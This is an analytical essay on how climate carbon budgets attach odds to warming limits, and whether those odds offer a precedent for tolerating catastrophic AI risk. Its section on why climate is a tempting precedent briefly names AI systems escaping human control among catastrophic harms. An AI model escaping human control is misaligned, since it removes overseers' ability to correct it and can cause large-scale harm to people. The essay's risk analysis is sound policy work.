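# Probabilistic Climate Targets as a Comparison for Tolerating Catastrophic AI Risk

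## What it means to attach odds to a climate target

A climate target is a limit on global warming, most often 1.5°C or 2°C above the 1850–1900 average, that governments aim not to exceed. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, so scientists who convert such a limit into an allowance of emissions have to attach a probability to the result. This allowance, called the remaining carbon budget, is the CO2 that the world can still emit from a stated date while keeping a stated chance of holding warming below the limit. The 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, includes the words "with a given probability" in its definition of the budget.

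*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) puts the carbon budget for a 67 percent chance of staying below 2°C at 860 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. At present emissions of about 42 billion tonnes a year, that would last some twenty years. If the world emits exactly that much and then stops, it will have kept to the budget but will still face a 33 percent chance of passing 2°C, a risk that was part of the plan from the start.

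Physics did not dictate that particular chance. Forster gives budgets for a range of odds, and a planner can pick any of them:

| Chance of staying below 2°C | Chance of passing 2°C | Budget from 2026 (billion tonnes CO2) | Years at present emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 600 | 14 |
| 83% | 17% | 690 | 16 |
| 67% | 33% | 860 | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | 1,050 | 25 |
| 33% | 67% | 1,310 | 31 |

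Moving from 67 to 90 percent costs 260 billion tonnes, or about six years of emissions. Settling for even odds buys another 190 billion.

The percentages also reflect uncertainty in only one quantity, the warming caused by each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 (TCRE), so a 67 percent chance holds only if several other things go as assumed. One assumption is that other pollutants are cut steeply, with methane falling by about half between 2020 and 2050. Forster estimates that the budget could be around 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller depending on how those cuts go.

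### The Paris Agreement contains no odds

In Article 2 of the Paris Agreement, adopted on 12 December 2015, governments set the aim of holding the temperature rise to "well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels" and of "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5 °C" (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Paris Agreement*, 2016). They added that this would significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change. They did not specify how likely they wanted success to be for either limit, or how far below 2 °C counts as "well below".

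The omission matters when judging whether the world is on course. In the decision adopting the Agreement, published by the UNFCCC (the UN climate convention), governments expressed serious concern about the gap between their pledges for 2020 and emission pathways "consistent with" the two temperature goals. They did not state what odds a pathway must offer to count as consistent. By Forster's current figures, a path with an even chance of staying within 2°C and a path with a 90 percent chance are 450 billion tonnes apart, so a policy could meet the goal at even odds but not at 90 percent.

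The treaty does not give a probability, so analysts have to supply one. *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), summarises a scenario in which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) did so. Warming exceeds 1.5°C, with a 66 percent chance that the excess stays within about 0.3°C, and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. This scenario requires emissions to be 26 percent below the 2019 level in 2030 and 46 percent below it in 2035. Both figures depend on the probability UNEP used.

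### "Likely" as a technical word

Sixty-six percent is also the lower edge of a word. IPCC authors write in a controlled vocabulary so that "likely" means the same in a chapter on glaciers as in one on rainfall. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave these meanings, and the IPCC kept them in 2021:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
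|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |

Authors may add a few finer terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95 percent and above. The bands overlap on purpose: an outcome with a 95 percent probability is also "likely". A statement that warming will "likely" stay below 2°C therefore promises at least 66 percent and perhaps a good deal more, whereas a 67 percent budget sits at the very bottom of the band. (Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy, so the difference between 66 and 67 carries no weight. Both are two thirds.)

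On this scale, if staying below 2°C is "likely", then exceeding it is "unlikely", even when the chance of exceeding it is 33 percent. Few people would call a one-in-three chance of a plane crash unlikely, and Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers interpret these terms differently depending on how bad the outcome seems. They also warn that people react worse to a 10 percent chance of dying than to a 90 percent chance of surviving, and they suggest reporting both. By that advice, every carbon budget should list its chance of failure next to its chance of success, as in the table above.

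"Likely" can describe missing a target as well as meeting one. In May 2026, the World Meteorological Organization forecast that average temperature over 2026–2030 is "likely (75% chance)" to exceed 1.5°C, as quoted by the Red Cross and Red Crescent's Climate Centre. The term describes how sure scientists are. Mastrandrea and colleagues do not propose that 66 percent is sure enough to plan on, and a government that plans on it is making a different kind of judgement, about how much risk to accept.

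### Risk tolerance, declared and inferred

That judgement is a risk tolerance, the probability of a stated harm that a society or organisation is willing to accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, prefer the term "risk threshold" and treat the two as synonyms. A usable tolerance pairs a likelihood with a severity and specifies which events count and over what period. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

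Compared with these, "a 33 percent chance of passing 2°C" is incomplete because it attaches a likelihood to a temperature rather than to a harm.

The aviation and nuclear figures are tolerances that a regulator set in writing and is accountable for. Other tolerances can only be inferred from conduct. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, found that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance like aviation's. Each developer had instead set one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and most outsiders had no way to tell what it was.

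A tolerance inferred from conduct is weaker evidence than a declared one. A driver who speeds may have weighed the extra danger and accepted it, misjudged it, or not thought about it at all, and an observer cannot tell which. The inference is harder still with 190-odd governments, because their total emissions may be a result that none of them wanted. Governments' conduct on climate already does not match their declared aim of keeping warming "well below 2 °C". UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects 2.8°C of warming this century on the current-policies path, which assumes governments keep the measures now in force and add none.

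Regulators who have to settle on an acceptable level of risk have gone about it in three main ways, according to Koessler and colleagues:

- Revealed preference takes the tolerance from what people already do. Britain's Health and Safety Executive looked at the risks people run in everyday activities such as driving, and American nuclear regulators looked at the risk society accepts from coal, the competing source of electricity.
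- Copying takes the number from another industry or country. Most regulators seem to have done this, which may be why so many of them share a limit of one in a million per year for the death of an individual. For accidents that kill 1,000 people the agreement disappears: accepted figures run from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, so a good deal depends on whom one copies.
- Cost-benefit analysis weighs the harm against the benefits of the activity and the cost of making it safer. Few regulators have attempted it systematically, the maritime industry being the notable exception. Koessler and colleagues suspect that AI may need it anyway, since no other industry may offer comparable benefits.

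A climate comparison can support a tolerance for AI risk in two ways, which lead to different numbers. One is to copy the two-thirds convention from climate planning and apply it to AI. The other is to argue from revealed preference, using the emissions that governments actually permit, which gives a much looser tolerance. Evidence against one argument may not affect the other.

### Why climate is a tempting precedent

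Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause or enable very large-scale harm, for instance by helping terrorists acquire biological weapons or by escaping human control. Campos and colleagues note that experts have warned of harms as severe as human extinction. The familiar risk tolerances fit such harms badly because they concern a single aircraft or reactor and the people nearby.

Climate change looks like a better match. The harm is global, and much of it falls on people who had no say in causing it. The probabilities are public, and scientists give them directly to governments. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) records that the IPCC approved the summary containing its budget table on 6 August 2021. IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing for policymakers, gives 130 billion tonnes as the amount left for an even chance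 of staying within 1.5°C. Governments have also acted, at least in the sense that the Paris Agreement obliges each of them to submit a climate plan every five years, and UNEP then compares those plans with pathways with stated odds.

There is no similar target for AI risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that past incidents supply little data, so estimates of AI risk rely on modelling and expert judgement. They also note that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the risk they would take. Someone looking for a number can find one in climate policy, where its association with a treaty gives it authority.

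The world plans its climate policy around a one-in-three chance of failure, but "failure" here means missing the climate target, which is not necessarily a catastrophe. Those odds alone therefore don't show that society would tolerate a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe.

### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

The chance of missing a limit is the probability that warming passes a stated temperature by any margin at all. This is the 33 percent in the 2°C budget. Forster's figures show how small the miss can be: 860 billion tonnes is also the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.9°C. A world that spends it should expect roughly 1.9°C, and in some of the cases that count as failures it would end up only a tenth of a degree or so above the limit. (The limit refers to lasting, human-caused warming, so one hot year does not count as a miss. The year 2024 came in at 1.52°C,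 while human-caused warming had reached only 1.37°C by 2025, according to the IGCC briefing.)

According to Eos, UNEP found that the world is virtually certain to exceed 1.5°C of warming on current policies, and that it has a 21 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C even if governments carry out all their pledges. Hardly anyone concludes from these odds that catastrophe is virtually certain.

The chance of extreme warming is the probability of ending up far above the limit, such as at 4°C when the central expectation was 2°C or 3°C. This is a tail risk, meaning that the outcome is improbable but far worse than expected. It cannot be worked out from the chance of missing the limit alone, because two emission paths could each have a 33 percent chance of exceeding 2°C but differ in how far their worst cases exceed it. The IPCC holds that warming substantially above its "very likely" range cannot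 be ruled out, even in low-emission scenarios.

The chance of catastrophe concerns what happens to people, so estimating it also requires estimating how temperatures would affect harvests, coastlines, states and mortality. The IPCC treats this separately from extreme warming. Its "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", such as a sharp increase in Antarctic ice loss, could occur even if warming stays within the expected range, and their probability may be low or simply not well known. People might also cope with extreme warming better than feared. Existential catastrophe is a narrower category, limited to human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

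One line of arithmetic connects these quantities. Divide the possible warming into bands, and

P(catastrophe) = sum over all bands of P(warming in band) × P(catastrophe, given warming in that band).

If, hypothetically, an emissions path has a 33 percent chance of passing 2°C and a 1 percent chance of passing 4°C, and catastrophe follows in one out of ten cases above 4°C and never below it, then the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent. That is 330 times smaller than the chance of passing 2°C. The real ratio could be very different, because the probability of catastrophe at a given temperature is the least known part of the calculation. But applying the 33 percent figure to catastrophic AI risk in effect assumes that passing 2°C always causes catastrophe.

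In the AI debate, the number in question is usually the chance of catastrophe itself. A warming limit is more like what Koessler and colleagues call a capability threshold, a level of ability in an AI model at which developers must add safeguards. Like temperature, capability is an indirect proxy for harm, and a developer could cross the threshold without anyone being harmed.

Even when the three probabilities are kept separate, people can draw conflicting lessons from the climate odds. One view is that society has accepted these odds, because governments knew them and kept emitting, which revealed how much risk of disaster they will tolerate. Another is that society never accepted them, because analysts chose the percentages, emissions resulted from a failure to cooperate, and the people exposed did not consent. A third is that the odds reflect a badly managed risk, which makes them a poor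 standard for AI whether or not anyone agreed to them.

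## How a carbon budget carries a 66 percent chance

The warming that CO2 causes is close to proportional to the total amount ever emitted, and the timing of the emissions hardly matters. As CO2 builds up in the air, each extra tonne traps a little less heat than the one before, but the oceans also take up a smaller share of the carbon and the heat, and the two effects roughly cancel. The warming per tonne emitted, called the TCRE, has a central estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, so a year of emissions at the present 42 billion tonnes adds about 0.02°C.

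A carbon budget comes with a percentage because nearly all the terms in its calculation are uncertain. If CO2 were the only pollutant and scientists knew exactly how much warming each tonne caused, they could drop the other terms and get a budget with no percentage by dividing the warming still allowed by the warming per tonne.

### The budget equation

Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets*, set out the equation behind the IPCC's 2021 budgets. With simpler symbols it reads:

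B = (L − H − N − Z) ÷ TCRE − F − E

B is the remaining carbon budget. The terms in brackets are in degrees, and F and E are in billions of tonnes of CO2. For a limit of 2°C, the central values are roughly these:

| Term | IPCC, 2021 | Forster, 2026 | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| L: the warming limit | 2.00°C | 2.00°C | None, since it is a choice |
| H: human-caused warming to date | 1.07°C | 1.24°C | 1.0 to 1.5°C (2026) |
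| N: further warming from other pollutants | 0.22°C | 0.18°C | About ±0.1°C from physics, and a similar amount from policy |
| Z: warming from CO2 after emissions stop | 0°C | 0°C | ±0.19°C |
| TCRE, per 1,000 billion tonnes | 0.45°C | 0.45°C | ±0.18°C |
| F: CO2 from Earth-system feedbacks | 24 | 20 | ±90 (2021), ±74 (2026) |
| E: recent emissions | 208 | 213 | Small |

(The values for N are partly inferred. Lamboll and colleagues give 0.22°C for pathways that hold warming to 2°C, and this figure reproduces the IPCC's central budget. The 0.18°C is whatever makes Forster's central budget come out right.)

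H is a ten-year average, which smooths out unusually hot and cold years. Forster combines three statistical methods for separating human influence from the effects of volcanoes, the sun and natural swings, and sets the range wide enough to cover the 5th to 95th percentiles of all three. A ten-year average describes the middle of its decade, so E subtracts the CO2 emitted since then from the budget.

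Some of the uncertainty in H comes from the IPCC's estimate of pre-industrial temperature, which it considers accurate only to about 0.2°C. Lamboll and colleagues argue that this uncertainty makes no difference to future harm. If the nineteenth century was 0.1°C colder than scientists think, the damage they now associate with 2°C of warming would correspond to 2.1°C, but the damage itself would be the same.

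N depends on both physics and politics. Methane and nitrous oxide add warming, while sulphur particles reflect sunlight, so cleaning up the air exposes warming the particles had masked. Scientists estimate the total by running emission scenarios through an emulator, a simple climate model tuned to imitate the large ones. The result is sensitive to its inputs. Revising one emulator's record of past particle emissions lowered the central 1.5°C budget by more than 100 billion tonnes. Revisions can also cancel out. RealClimate (2021) calls it "pure luck" that several updates to the science left the IPCC's estimate of N unchanged between 2018 and 2021.

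The budget also depends on the choice of scenario. Lamboll and colleagues got 1.5°C budgets from 80 to 490 billion tonnes using different economic models and storylines about population, cities and education. Governments have some control over where in that range the budget falls, because they can cut methane, but they have no control over TCRE.

Z is the warming that CO2 continues to cause after net emissions reach zero. The oceans keep warming for a long time, which raises the surface temperature, but they also keep absorbing CO2, which lowers it. The notes to the IPCC's *Figure 5.31* give a central estimate of zero, and scientists are not confident whether Z is positive or negative. Even if it is negative, cooling that comes after temperatures have peaked cannot keep the peak below the limit. When Lamboll and colleagues counted only the warming half of the range, the budget for an even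 chance of staying below 2°C fell by 155 billion tonnes, and the one for 1.5°C fell by more than a third.

F covers the CO2 that warming releases from sources missing from most climate models, such as thawing permafrost. In 2018 the IPCC subtracted a flat 100 billion tonnes from the budget for this, according to RealClimate. In 2021 it replaced that figure with 26 billion tonnes per further degree of warming, give or take 97 billion. The range is so wide that these feedbacks could slightly increase the budget.

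### Where the percentage enters

TCRE depends on how much of the emitted CO2 stays in the air and how much warming that CO2 produces. The IPCC's 2021 range was 0.27 to 0.63°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. To turn this range into probabilities, researchers use a bell curve centred on 0.45°C with a standard deviation of 0.18°C. The Earth has only one TCRE, so the curve describes scientists' uncertainty about its value.

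A planner who wants an even chance of staying below 2°C divides by the median of the curve. For a 67 percent chance, the planner divides by a higher value, 0.53 on this curve, which the true TCRE has a 67 percent chance of falling below. The budget is smaller because it allows for CO2 causing somewhat more warming than the best estimate.

The following is the author's arithmetic, using the 2021 inputs. The warming left for CO2 is 2.00 − 1.07 − 0.22 − 0 = 0.71°C. Dividing by 0.45 gives 1,578 billion tonnes. Subtracting 24 for feedbacks and 208 for recent emissions leaves 1,346. Changing nothing but the TCRE gives the other rows:

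| Chance of staying below 2°C | TCRE used | Budget from 2020 (author's arithmetic) | Budget from 2020 (IPCC, 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| 67% | 0.53 | 1,110 | 1,150 |
| 83% | 0.62 | 910 | 900 |

The simple version comes within 10 billion tonnes of the IPCC's figures at 50 and 83 percent, but is 40 billion tonnes below the IPCC's figure at 67 percent. That 40-billion-tonne gap equals about 0.02°C of warming, and some of it comes from rounding, since the IPCC gave its budgets to the nearest 50 billion tonnes.

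The percentage covers only the uncertainty in TCRE, because every other term stayed at its central value. Lamboll and colleagues also included the uncertainty in Z and in feedbacks, then tested the effect of treating Z as known exactly. The 2°C budget rose by 4 billion tonnes at even odds, 57 billion at 66 percent and 172 billion at 90 percent. Leaving out Z's uncertainty therefore barely changes the central estimate but makes the safer budgets look considerably larger than they should.

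### The budgets in 2026

Forster uses the same method. These are the amounts of CO2, in billions of tonnes, that the world can emit from the start of 2026:

| Warming limit | 10% chance of staying below | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 480 | 340 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 1.6°C | 840 | 630 | 430 | 320 | 240 | 170 | 130 |
| 1.7°C | 1,210 | 930 | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 | 250 |
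| 1.8°C | 1,570 | 1,220 | 870 | 680 | 550 | 430 | 370 |
| 1.9°C | 1,940 | 1,510 | 1,090 | 860 | 700 | 560 | 480 |
| 2.0°C | 2,300 | 1,800 | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 | 600 |

The budgets in each row are spread unevenly around the 50 percent figure. At 2°C, raising the chance from 50 to 83 percent shrinks the budget by 360 billion tonnes, while lowering the chance to 17 percent adds 750 billion. This happens because the budget calculation divides by TCRE, so a low TCRE raises the budget more than an equally unlikely high one lowers it.

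For 1.5°C there is very little left at any odds a cautious planner would want. The 83 percent budget was 30 billion tonnes, less than nine months of emissions, so at the present rate the world had used it up by about the middle of September 2026. The even-odds budget of 130 billion lasts a little over three years. (Forster expects human-caused warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030, but the two dates need not match exactly, since other pollutants and the delayed effects of CO2 also move the temperature.)

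Even these small budgets may be too large. Forster notes that including the omitted uncertainties makes some budgets negative for the lower temperature limits at high probabilities. A negative budget means that the world has already emitted too much to have that chance of staying below the limit. It would have to overshoot the limit and then remove CO2 from the air to come back down. The calculation assumes that removing a tonne of CO2 cools the planet about as much as emitting one warms it. This is probably fair for small amounts, but in some models it holds less well for large ones.

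The budgets have also shrunk by more than the world has emitted. In 2021, the IPCC's central figure for 1.5°C was about 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. It has since fallen by some 370 billion, to 130 billion. Six years of emissions account for about 250 billion of that drop. Around 100 billion more comes from better modelling of the particles that mask warming, and a few tens of billions come from recent years being hotter than expected.

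Revisions can also increase the budget. Cosmos' *Three years until we reach 1.5°C global warming, scientists warn* reported that the previous year's edition also gave 130 billion tonnes, counted from the start of 2025, for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The world then emitted roughly 42 billion tonnes, but the figure did not change. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory*, estimated human-caused warming rose less than scientists had expected, which largely offset the year's emissions.

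A small change in the equation is enough to offset a year of emissions. With each new edition, the ten-year window for H moves forward by a year. The period for E moves with it, so E stays at a little over 200 billion tonnes, and the new emissions appear mainly in H, as about 0.02°C of extra warming. If a revision to the temperature record lowers H by the same 0.02°C, the budget does not shrink to reflect that year's emissions. In 2026, Forster switched to a new version of one of the main temperature records, which slightly lowered the estimate of past warming. The 42 billion tonnes are still in the atmosphere, the oceans and the forests, but the previous year's estimate had placed the world a little too close to the limit.

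The same sensitivity explains why research groups can disagree about 1.5°C while agreeing about 2°C. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists even-odds estimates from the Global Carbon Project, an international network that tracks emissions. The project's 2°C budget of 1,055 billion tonnes is almost identical to Forster's 1,050 billion. Its 1.5°C budget of 170 billion tonnes is nearly a third larger than Forster's 130 billion, but the difference again amounts to only about 0.02°C.

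### How far a kept budget can miss

Suppose that the world keeps to the 67 percent budget for 2°C, 860 billion tonnes, and turns out to be unlucky. Running the equation backwards shows how hot it gets:

Peak warming = H + N + Z + TCRE × (B + F + E)

With the 2026 values, H and N add up to 1.42°C, and TCRE is multiplied by 1,093 billion tonnes. At the central TCRE, warming peaks at about 1.91°C. The table gives the other outcomes, again by the author's arithmetic, next to those for a world that had kept to the IPCC's budget of 1,150 billion tonnes from 2020. Only 5 percent of outcomes exceed the 95th-percentile outcome.

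| Outcome | Peak warming, 1,150 billion tonnes from 2020 | Peak warming, 860 billion tonnes from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 1.91°C | 1.91°C |
| 67th percentile | 2.02°C | 2.00°C |
| 83rd percentile | 2.15°C | 2.10°C |
| 95th percentile | 2.32°C | 2.24°C |
| 99th percentile | 2.49°C | 2.37°C |

The misses are small because most of the warming has already happened, and in this calculation the uncertain TCRE affects only the last half a degree or so. Even if CO2 turned out to cause twice as much warming per tonne as the central estimate, the world would peak at about 2.4°C. The 2021 budget could miss by more because more of the emissions were still to come, so a higher TCRE than expected would have applied to more tonnes.

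So far only TCRE has varied. The next table adds the other uncertainties one group at a time for the 860 billion tonne budget. It treats each as an independent bell curve and combines them by adding the squares of their standard deviations. For other pollutants, it uses Lamboll and colleagues' 210 billion tonnes as one standard deviation for the physics and Forster's 200 billion as one standard deviation for how far governments cut them.

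| Uncertainties included (author's arithmetic) | Chance of passing 2°C | Chance of passing 2.3°C | Chance of passing 2.5°C | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCRE only | 33% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.24°C | 2.37°C |
| Plus warming after emissions stop | 38% | 8% | 2% | 2.36°C | 2.55°C |
| Plus other pollutants and feedbacks | 39% | 10% | 3% | 2.42°C | 2.62°C |
| Plus warming to date (±0.25°C) | 41% | 16% | 7% | 2.56°C | 2.83°C |

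The chance of exceeding the limit rises only from 33 to 41 percent, while the chance of passing 2.5°C rises from about one in 700 to one in 14. The published odds are therefore a bit optimistic but good enough for anyone concerned mainly with the limit. They are inadequate for assessing extreme warming because they leave out most of that risk.

Much of the risk comes from warming after emissions stop, and less comes from other pollutants and feedbacks. This fits the published work. When Lamboll and colleagues added the physical uncertainty in other pollutants to their 2°C budget, its 17-to-83-percent range shifted only from 650–2,270 to 600–2,240 billion tonnes. The last row of the table probably overstates the risk. It includes the uncertainty about the nineteenth-century baseline, which doesn't affect future harm, and it treats errors in past warming as unrelated to errors in TCRE, even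 though scientists use past warming to help estimate TCRE. For the 2021 budget, the first three groups of uncertainties together give about 2.5°C at the 95th percentile and 2.7°C at the 99th.

The bell curve is an assumption. It is symmetrical and allows a small chance, under 1 percent, that CO2 cools the planet. A log-normal curve rules this out and has a longer tail on the hot side. If the same share of the log-normal curve lies between 0.27 and 0.63, and only TCRE varies, the chance of passing 2°C falls from 33 to 28 percent, but the 99th percentile of warming rises from 2.37 to 2.63°C. So the odds of meeting a target can improve while the worst cases get worse. The evidence doesn't settle which curve is right that far into the tail, and neither curve allows for a feedback that scientists have missed. The 99th-percentile figures are accurate to a few tenths of a degree at best.

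Even so, most failures would exceed the limit only slightly. If only TCRE varies, about half of the 33 percent chance of failure lies between 2.0 and 2.1°C, and more than nine-tenths lies below 2.3°C. Including other pollutants, feedbacks and warming after emissions stop raises the chance of failure to 39 percent, but about three-quarters of that still lies below 2.3°C. Even in the widest case, the probability of passing 3°C is around 0.3 percent, though an estimate that far into the tail depends heavily on the assumed probability distribution.

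As a precedent for AI, the two-thirds convention shows planners working with a one-in-three chance of missing the temperature target, usually by a small margin, not a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

All of this describes a world that stops at 860 billion tonnes. On the current-policies path, the world emits far more than that.

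## Who chose the odds, and on what grounds

Governments used the 2°C limit for years before anyone attached odds to it. The American economist William Nordhaus suggested a similar limit in the mid-1970s, arguing that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside its range over the last several hundred thousand years. He offered this as a first guess and admitted that his way of setting a standard was unsatisfactory. In June 1996, European environment ministers made it official policy that warming should not exceed 2°C above the pre-industrial level. They also agreed that CO2 concentrations below 550 parts per million should guide efforts to cut emissions.

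Those two numbers were inconsistent. In the scenario tables of the IPCC (2007), a CO2 concentration of 485 to 570 parts per million, with the other greenhouse gases that would accompany it, eventually warms the planet by 3.2 to 4.0°C. Even if climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2) is at the bottom of its likely range, the planet warms by 2.2°C. The ministers had said "below" 550, so a much lower concentration would also have satisfied them, but a concentration near 550 would probably have warmed the planet well past their limit. Someone would have noticed the inconsistency if the ministers had needed to state a probability.

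In 2005 the heads of government of all 25 EU members endorsed a 2°C limit on warming. The IPCC cited this as an example of governments trying to define how much climate change is acceptable. The leaders specified a temperature but not what chance of exceeding it they would accept. In 2007 the IPCC still grouped emission scenarios by greenhouse gas concentration rather than by their odds of exceeding a given temperature, and even the strictest group had central warming estimates of 2.0 to 2.4°C.

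### How two-thirds became the convention

Meinshausen and colleagues (2009), in *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C*, linked total CO2 emissions to the chance of exceeding 2°C. They ran a simple climate model many times with different plausible settings and counted how often warming passed 2°C. If the world emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2000 and 2049, the chance was 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 42 percent depending on the estimate of climate sensitivity used. At 1,440 billion tonnes, it was 50 percent. A government could use these results to convert the 2°C limit into a limit on CO2 emissions once it decided what chance of failure it would accept.

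In the Copenhagen Accord of December 2009, governments repeated that they would hold warming below 2°C and again gave no odds. Anderson and Bows (2011), in *Beyond 'dangerous' climate change*, pointed out that the EU and the British government had not quantified the risk they considered acceptable either, and inferred a figure from the wording of official statements. Britain's climate secretary had spoken of "a maximum of two degrees", and the EU of measures to "ensure" that warming went no higher. They argued that, on the IPCC's likelihood scale, such statements imply at most a 5 to 33 percent chance of exceeding the limit, even on a highly conservative reading.

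This inference is shaky, because the IPCC designed its scale to express how sure scientists are. A minister who says "maximum" has not chosen 33 percent over 20 or 5, and may not have been thinking about probabilities at all. The argument does show that an even chance of failure is hard to reconcile with the words.

UNEP's first *Emissions Gap Report*, in 2010, measured how far the Copenhagen pledges fell short of 2°C. The size of that gap depends on the chosen probability of staying below the limit. Governments had chosen the temperature, but the scientists who wrote the report chose the probability, basing the headline gap on a "likely" chance. They estimated that for this chance the world should emit about 44 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases (measured as CO2 equivalent) in 2020, and that the pledges would leave emissions 5 to 9 billion tonnes higher. They also reported results for a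 "medium" chance, of 50 to 66 percent.

Other advisers chose different odds from the same science. Hoskins's slides, *UK Committee on Climate Change*, compare two national recommendations from this period. Germany's advisory council on global change proposed a budget with a 30 percent chance of exceeding 2°C. The British committee on which Hoskins sat proposed one with a 50 percent chance, but it had also set a condition on much greater warming.

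### Britain's 1 percent criterion

Parliament created the Committee on Climate Change in 2008 to recommend national emissions targets. In its first report, *Building a low-carbon economy* (2008), the Committee advised Britain to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 80 percent below the 1990 level by 2050. This was to be Britain's part in a global effort with two aims. The central estimate of warming in 2100 should stay "as close to 2°C as possible", and "extremely dangerous climate change" should be very unlikely. As an example of the second aim, the Committee gave a probability below 1 percent that warming reaches 4°C.

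The documents differ on how firm the 1 percent was. *Building a Low-Carbon Economy*, a presentation by Skea, another member of the Committee, lists it as half of a "decision rule". Hoskins's slides give the criterion as a "very low" probability of reaching 3 to 4°C, without a percentage. By 2013, when the Committee asked the public for evidence for its *Review of the Fourth Carbon Budget*, the objective had become a "very low chance" of exceeding 4°C by 2100. The Committee kept its commitment to "very low", which it had initially explained as 1 percent.

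The criteria influenced the calculation, which Hoskins describes. Jason Lowe of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, ran a simple climate model on several paths for global emissions, varying climate sensitivity, the rate at which heat mixes into the ocean, and the strength of carbon-cycle feedbacks. Emissions peaked in 2016 in some paths and in 2028 in others, then fell at different rates. The Committee preferred two paths in which emissions peaked in 2016 and CO2 then fell by 3 or 4 percent a year. These paths bring global emissions down to between 20 and 24 billion tonnes in 2050, or 2.1 to 2.6 tonnes per person. To reach that level per person, Britain had to cut its emissions by about 80 percent.

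According to an LSE briefing (2014), the government based its 2050 target on the Committee's interim advice, which had the same two aims. Parliament wrote the 80 percent target into law but left the 1 percent figure in the advice. Net zero replaced the 80 percent target in 2019.

The two halves of the rule had different grounds. Skea presents the rule as the result of an assessment of damage, and "extremely dangerous" is plainly a judgement about harm. The odds on 2°C were more of a concession. The think tank ippr's *High stakes* had looked for pathways with a high likelihood of success, but Anderson and Bows quote the Committee's conclusion that it was "not now possible to ensure with high likelihood" that warming stays below 2°C. The Committee therefore settled for roughly even odds on 2°C and was strict about 4°C instead.

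No other official criterion in this history puts a number on the tail itself. It names an outcome, a probability and a date, so it comes closer to a declared tolerance than any carbon budget does. Someone who wanted to copy climate policy's attitude to disaster, and not its attitude to missing a target, would start from 1 percent and not from 33. (Like 2°C, 4°C is still a temperature, so the chance of catastrophe itself could be lower or higher than 1 percent.)

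The Committee's summary does not explain why a 1 percent chance of 4°C is low enough. The Committee made that judgement itself, although the same summary says that judging whether the risks of nuclear waste and weapons proliferation are acceptable is beyond its remit. Spread evenly over the years from 2008 to 2100, a 1 percent chance is about one in 9,000 a year. This is slightly above the limit of one in 10,000 a year that British nuclear regulators set for the risk of death to a single member of the public, beyond which they consider the risk unacceptable. The comparison is loose, since 4°C of warming is not an accident that could happen in any given year, but it suggests that the Committee did not take 1 percent from ordinary safety regulation.

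The figure also depends heavily on how uncertain the modellers thought they were. Carbon Commentary's *A time to resurrect Prudence?* (2009) called the Committee's central result an arithmetic consequence of its assumptions about CO2 absorption and climate sensitivity, and the chance of 4°C is more exposed to such assumptions than the central estimate is. Suppose, for illustration, that the central estimate is 2.1°C and the uncertainty follows a bell curve:

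| Standard deviation of warming | Chance of passing 2°C | Chance of passing 4°C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8°C | 55% | 0.9% |
| 1.0°C | 54% | 3% |
| 1.2°C | 53% | 6% |

Widening the probability distribution for warming by half hardly changes the chance of exceeding 2°C but makes exceeding 4°C six times as likely. A modeller who underestimates the uncertainty could therefore meet a 1 percent criterion without any cut in emissions. Any tolerance for rare outcomes has this weakness.

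Critics at the time mostly attacked the other half of the rule. Anderson and Bows found that the analysis behind Britain's carbon budgets assumed a 63 percent chance of exceeding 2°C, which they could not reconcile with ministers describing 2°C as a maximum. *Reviewing the 4th carbon budget*, a submission from the campaign group Sandbag, objected that a 37 percent chance of success was unusually low. The Committee itself later described the odds as "roughly 50:50". Both figures are compatible with "as close to 2°C as possible", because a central estimate a little above 2°C gives worse than even odds. Both also hold only if other countries together keep to their shares, since Britain could not bring about the global path needed to meet the criterion it adopted.

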